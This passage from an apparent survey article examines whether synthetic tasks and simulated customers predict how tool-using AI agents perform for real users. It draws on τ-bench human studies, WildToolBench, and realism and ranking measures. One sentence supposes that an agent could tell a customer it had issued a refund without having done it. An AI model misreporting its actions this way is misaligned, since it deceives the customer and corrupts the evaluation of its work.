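More environments don't always help much. *ToolVerse* (2026) raised its BFCL score only from 35.0% to 37.5% by going from 100 environments to 422.

Adding more kinds of environment can even do harm. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images on up to 200 kinds of environment with a fixed amount of computing. Scores went up and down as they added more kinds. A single model trained on a mixture of environments did 10.7% worse than separate models trained on each one, but only 1.3% worse when text replaced the images. The harm is probably smaller for tool-use tasks, which are mostly text.

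Zhu and colleagues then chose environments by the abilities they train. They had GPT-5 break recorded attempts into abilities, such as identifying a target's position. A program picked environments one at a time, favouring those that added new abilities and avoiding those that pulled the training in conflicting directions. Training on the 30 it picked worked better than training on all 200. Similarly, a builder adding a ninth app could choose a calendar over another shop.

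The best split also depends on the price of an app. Tu and colleagues used about 546,000 tokens to generate a domain and 93,000 to generate a task, so a new domain took about as many tokens as six tasks. Spreading 1,024 tasks over 16 domains instead of two would add only about 8% to the total tokens. At the $20,000 that SemiAnalysis reported for a commercial copy of a website, 64 apps would cost $1.28 million, and new databases for the existing apps would add variety far more cheaply.

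A company that wants an agent only for its own booking system has one app to train on. SynthAPI's results don't show how it should divide its budget, because they measure how well agents handle unfamiliar apps. The company can still vary the databases and the distractor data, and its agent will work with a different database for every customer.

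## Testing whether synthetic tasks match real use

Szot and colleagues' models scored higher on AppWorld, which has human-written tasks, but the people who wrote them were building a benchmark and didn't need the tasks done. Nearly every benchmark score has the same limit. To find out how an agent will do with real customers, a builder has to compare the tasks, or the agent's results, with something real customers did.

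### Five kinds of mismatch

A generated task about returning a kettle can differ from a real return in several ways:

- The request may be too explicit. It gives the order number and the refund method, while a customer might write only "this doesn't work". Missing details matter, as the agents in Calendar Gym showed when requests left out the calendars' identifiers.
- The customer may be too helpful, answering every question fully and never losing patience.
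- The data may be too clean. The customer has one account, the kettle appears once in the catalogue, and the tools may be as tidy as the invented ones that ToolSpace's developers object to.
- The grading may not reflect what people care about. The verifier looks for a refund in the database, but the customer also cares how long the conversation took and whether the agent explained the delay.
- The mix of tasks may be wrong. Every return in the set is believable, but real customers mostly ask about something else.

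A wrong mix of tasks is harder for a careful reader to notice than an explicit request or an empty database, because it isn't visible in any single task.

### How the mix changes a score

Suppose an agent passes 90% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones. If 80% of the synthetic tasks are simple, the agent scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% on them. If only 30% of real requests are simple, it succeeds on 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of those. The synthetic score is 25 points higher than the real success rate, even if every task and verifier is sound.

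The wrong mix can also make a builder choose the wrong agent. In this table, agent B is slightly worse at simple tasks and much better at complex ones:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | Synthetic set, 80% simple | Real demand, 30% simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| Agent B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 66% |

A builder who knows the real proportions can correct the score by giving the complex tasks more weight, but the result then depends heavily on a few tasks. A set of 100 has only 20 complex ones, so the standard error is about 11 points for agent A's 40% on them and about 8 points for its corrected score of 55%. Increasing the number of complex tasks would help more than reweighting. Either way, the builder needs some real requests to estimate the proportions.

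### 451 people in place of the simulated customer

Two studies from 2026 tested the simulated customers in τ-bench by replacing them with people. The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 adults in the United States. They read τ-bench's instructions, played the customer in a chat with an agent running GPT-5.2, and then rated it. Three people did each of the 165 shop and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

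The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Luck probably contributed to that figure because it is the highest of many, but the standard error of the human figure is only about two points. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

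In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns and the participant's took eight. The customers' messages differed in similar ways across the whole set:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
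|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain wording | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted these with word lists and text patterns, so the figures are approximate. Counting errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as the one in short messages.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5 scored 72.4, almost the same as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

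Telling a model to act more like a person didn't fix the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so others might do better, but it shows that a builder who corrects one habit should check the others again.

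Newer benchmarks try to make the simulated customer more difficult or more lifelike. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) mentions τ-Trait, which controls traits such as impatience and confusion, and RealUserSim, which bases its users on profiles from real conversations. The paper also describes Tracer, a training method in which a simulated customer can become dissatisfied and end the conversation if the agent relies on it unnecessarily. Agents can usefully practice with an impatient simulator, but to predict their scores with real customers, a builder would also need to know how many of those customers are impatient.

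### When customers and the verifier disagree

The participants' ratings also provide a check on τ-bench's verifier, which grades each conversation as a pass or a failure. The participants rated 70.6% of the failures as successful and about a third of the passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same for both groups.

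The participants weren't necessarily right each time, because they couldn't check the database. An agent could tell them it had issued a refund and leave them satisfied without having done it. But this version of τ-bench also has many known grading faults. Refusals add to the confusion, because when the rules forbid what a customer wants and the agent explains this properly, the verifier may pass the agent even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. A builder can reduce the confusion by reporting completed requests, correct refusals and customer satisfaction separately.

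Asking the simulated customer to rate the agent doesn't solve the problem. As the customer, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In the second study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also examined whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34.

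The researchers chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks to cover a range of difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks at each success rate from zero to five out of five. Each participant did four of the 18 tasks with the same agent.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones.

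To summarise such gaps, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The error was 15.1 percentage points for the American participants as a whole, but it varied a lot between groups:

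| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of the first group and 33.4% of the second. The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The study doesn't establish why the American groups differed, but an average from one simulated customer would hide the gap.

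The pattern by difficulty is less certain than the gap between groups, because each level has only three tasks and its simulated rate comes from 15 attempts. Choosing tasks by their results also exaggerates the extremes. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then look easier with people even if they behave exactly like the simulator. When the researchers made the simulated customer less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level, though some of that movement was probably due to chance.

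The agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched customer models between tests could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers make tasks easier, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they make the hardest ones look harder. The designs explain much of the difference:

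| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451, United States | about 340, four countries |
| Tasks | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Simulated customers compared with people | 31 models | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
| Success with simulated customers | up to 77.8% | 50% |

The figure in the last row is 50% because the set has equal numbers of tasks at rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Even in that set, the simulated customer gave a slightly higher average than the American participants. The full benchmark has a larger share of tasks that agents usually complete, so overestimates on those tasks outweigh underestimates on the hardest ones. The two results are therefore compatible, and the difference between them is partly another effect of the mix of tasks.

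The studies agree that simulated customers are too polite and that the choice of model changes the score. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. In the simulated conversations, they blamed the agent for 48.9% of failures and the customer for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A builder who studied only the simulated failures would put too much effort into the agent's tool calls and too little into helping it deal with misunderstandings.

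Some of those human mistakes come from the experiment itself. A participant who misreads the script and asks for a blue bottle fails the task, but a real customer who asks for a blue bottle presumably wants one. Role-play may therefore make agents look worse than they would with real customers. It may also make them look better, because Zhou and colleagues used a language model to keep only the conversations in which the participant played the role well enough, and real customers aren't screened that way.

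A simulated customer that sounds like a person doesn't necessarily give an accurate score. Zhou and colleagues used a similar calibration measure and found an error of 8.1 points when comparing people with other people. The error was 9.6 for GPT-4o, despite its politeness, and 22.0 for HumanLike-7B, a model trained to converse like a person. A developer who only needs a rough success rate might get a good estimate from a customer that sounds artificial, but such a customer would be a poor choice for testing how the agent copes with one-word answers.

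### Tasks built from real requests

Companies that have real user logs can build tasks from them, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did at Tencent in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*. They studied a large collection of logs and found that people often combine several small jobs in one message, leave out details they mentioned earlier, and switch between giving tasks, asking questions and chatting.

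The resulting benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Language models wrote the tasks, using samples from the logs as examples, and people checked the tool calls. This keeps users' data private, but it also means the tasks are synthetic imitations of the logged requests.

The best of 57 models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed all four tasks in 14.5% of conversations. This score is low mostly because it requires four successes in a row. The same model got 61.0% of individual tasks right, and 0.61⁴ is about 14%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show what agents can do now.

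The drop in scores during a conversation is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 78% of first tasks right but only 50% of fourth tasks, which depend more on what came before. Every WildToolBench conversation has at least one request that relies on information from earlier messages, while Yu and colleagues put the share in BFCL at 15.7%. A builder whose customers refer back to earlier messages has good reason to test such requests separately.

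Surprisingly, GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5, getting 54.9% of tasks right compared with 49.1%. Models that do well on tidier benchmarks may struggle with real conversations. The scoring may also have lowered GPT-5's result, because it accepts only listed sequences of calls. Unnecessary calls made up 32% of GPT-5's errors, a larger share than for the other leading models, and some of them may have been harmless lookups that a user would never notice.

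WildToolBench also doesn't reproduce the mix in the logs. It has equal numbers of tasks that need one tool, several tools, a clarifying question or no tool at all. These are the scores of two models, with a last column for a hypothetical service in which 70% of requests need one tool and each other kind makes up 10%:

| | One tool | Several tools | Clarifying question | No tool | Equal mix | Mostly one tool |
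|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.5% | 36.7% | 28.9% | 64.8% | 48.7% | 58.2% |

The two models are nearly tied on the benchmark, but one would lead by 11 points in that service. Even tasks modelled on logs can give a misleading total score if someone chooses the mix of tasks for balance.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic and real requests in document search, where an assistant finds pages that answer a question. The real queries came from a survey conducted before the system's launch. People wrote short phrases about a few urgent matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines, while the generated queries were detailed and covered the whole document collection. Nearly half of the survey queries needed live data or a refusal. The generated queries always had an answer because a model had written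 them from the documents.

Because of this difference, a system that ignored the query and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on people's queries and 0.233 on the generated ones. A useless system can therefore score much better on a realistic mix of queries, so a builder needs to report results on rare requests separately, alongside the overall score.

In web search, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that people wrote shorter queries than a model did, although it compared only 51 human and 31 synthetic queries. Neither comparison involves an agent that changes data, such as one working for a shop or bank. People probably write briefly to those agents too, but the effect on an agent's score may differ in size.

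### Comparing the texts

The cheapest test of realism is to compare the wording of synthetic tasks with that of a reference set. Mai and colleagues, who made CuES, use the energy distance for this. They turn each instruction into a list of numbers based on how often it uses each word, with rarer words counting for more. If X is the reference set and Y the synthetic one, the distance is

E(X, Y) = 2·d(X, Y) − d(X, X) − d(Y, Y),

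where d is the average distance between an instruction from one set and an instruction from the other. They then divide E by the average distance between two different reference instructions. If the sets have the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and E is close to zero. If instructions are 1.0 apart on average within each set and 1.1 apart between the sets, E is 2.2 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.2.

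A low value shows that the two sets use similar words in similar proportions, but the tasks themselves may still differ. "Refund the kettle, then cancel the order" and "Cancel the order, then refund the kettle" contain the same words, but a shop may allow only one of those sequences. The result also depends on the reference set, and Mai and colleagues used the benchmarks' own tasks rather than real requests.

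*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons of tool calls. It measures how often each tool appears in the real and synthetic data, how many calls a task needs and which tool tends to follow which. It also checks whether each task makes sense, because synthetic data can resemble real data and still contain tasks that don't. In one example, a set of travel conversations had too few requests about sport, so the researchers replaced "art" with "sporting" in some requests. The assistant in those conversations still asked whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The similarity score was 0.95 out of 1, but the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%.

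SynAE's tests used three existing benchmarks as the "real" data. They show that the measures can detect deliberate damage. A company could apply the same measures to its own logs.

Comparing conversations word by word can make a simulated user look far more realistic than it is. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulator was given the goal of a real conversation and pursued it with an assistant. When only the text was compared, all the simulators looked close to real users, because both discussed the same subjects.

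They then had a language model describe how each user behaved, such as whether they gave all their requirements at once, and sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. On a scale where 0 means identical, the gap between two sets of real coding users was 0.028, while the gap between real users and the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246. For writing, the corresponding gaps were 0.020 and 0.466. Only a simulator trained on overlapping data came closer, at 0.411. Part of the gap may come from the assistant, since the simulators talked to a newer model than the real users did. Combining simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than using either alone, and requires no additional training.

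Some builders ask a language model whether the tasks seem realistic instead of comparing them with real data. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the new pipeline's questions as more realistic than TOUCAN's. Such a judge can catch absurd requests, but its ratings mainly reflect a language model's assumptions about what people write. If the generator's tasks reflect the same assumptions, they will get high ratings however much they differ from real customers' requests.

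### Comparing the ranking of agents

A builder with a small set of real tasks can check whether agents rank in the same order on them as on the synthetic tasks. This check suits a builder who only has to choose between agents, because the ranking can be right even when all the synthetic scores are too high. It doesn't show whether the top-ranked agent is good enough for, say, a bank to use.

The test is also easy to pass if the agents differ greatly in ability. To test SynAE, Wang and colleagues replaced more and more words in their reference tasks, until the tools followed one another in quite different patterns. The stronger models still beat the weaker ones, so the ranking stayed largely the same. They used only three agents, with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would be right one time in six.

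The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n agents without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order. With three agents, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.5, while with ten agents the same swap lowers it only to 0.99. A high correlation among ten agents can therefore hide a mistake at the top, where the builder is choosing. It's better to test several agents of similar ability and check the pairs that matter.

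### Why transfer is weaker evidence than it looks

Many projects train an agent on synthetic tasks and then test it on a human-written benchmark. An improvement shows that the agent learned something useful for that benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence that the synthetic tasks resemble real work.

The agent may have learned the format of tool calls or learned not to give up early, which almost any sound tasks could teach. The benchmark may also be artificial in the same way as the training set. An agent that practises with a polite simulated customer will probably do better on τ²-Bench, whose customer is also a language model, but the improvement may shrink with people who type only a few words at a time. Someone who builds training tasks after studying the benchmark closely may also copy its style without copying any of its tasks.

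The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion about whether synthetic tasks help. As a baseline for their method, Huang and colleagues, the BehaviorPilot team, generated tasks without it, simply adding more environments and more tasks. Training Qwen3-8B on 16,000 of these tasks raised its BFCL multi-turn score from 41.9% to 45.6% but lowered its score on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service agents, from 30.0% to 24.3%. A paper that reported only BFCL would have made the data look like good training for tool use and missed the decline in customer service.

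Several benchmarks with different kinds of users and grading are better evidence than one. They still can't replace a comparison with real requests, because they may all lack the same features of real use.

### Useful practice doesn't have to be realistic

Training tasks can be useful without matching real use. Pilots practise engine failures far more often than engines fail, and an agent may need many examples of a rare error to learn to handle it.

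BehaviorPilot divides tool use into 100 behaviours, such as recovering from an error, and tests the agent on 50 tasks for each. It then writes new training tasks for each behaviour in proportion to how often the agent fails at it, regardless of how often customers would need it. After three rounds, the model scored 52.3% on BFCL and 50.7% on τ²-Bench. With the same number of new tasks spread equally over the behaviours, it scored 47.5% and 48.9%. The difference on τ²-Bench is small, but the agent clearly improved even though nobody matched the mix of tasks to real demand. After reinforcement learning, the finished model averaged 40.6% over three benchmarks, compared with 27.8% before any of this training.

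To predict real performance, a test needs tasks in the same proportions as real use. If half of its tasks involve rare errors, the pass rate doesn't show how often the agent would succeed in real use. The same pipeline can also produce training tasks, but those need to cover whatever the agent has yet to learn. Even training tasks can't depart too far from real use, because an agent that practises only with customers who volunteer every detail may never learn to ask.

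### Trials with people and results after launch

Trials with people test what text comparisons miss, including how the agent handles vague answers and whether customers think it helped. They don't have to cover every task. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes.

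A small trial can find only large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like that between 63.6% and 77.8%, at the usual 5% significance level, a builder needs about 160 conversations of each kind. Detecting a five-point gap takes well over a thousand of each. The participants should also resemble the expected customers, since Seshadri and colleagues found differences between groups. If participants follow a script, the trial tests how they talk but not what they want. Letting them bring their own tasks would test both, but somebody would then have to judge each result by hand.

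Results after launch come closest to answering the question, because the requests, the data and the consequences are real. A shop can count how often customers come back about the same problem, ask for a human or have a refund reversed. These figures can also mislead, because some customers never notice a mistake and others give up without complaining. People also learn what the agent can't do and stop asking for it, so its success rate can rise without any improvement in the agent. To compare two agents fairly, the shop has to assign customers to them at random.

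Neither study of simulated customers tracked an agent in real use, so neither shows how well a trial with paid participants predicts the agent's performance there. A company can check this at little risk by letting the agent propose tool calls for real requests while staff do the work. Comparing the proposals with what the staff did would test the agent on untidy data and on the mix of requests the company actually receives. It would not show how customers react to the agent's questions. To learn that, the company would have to let the agent talk to some of them.
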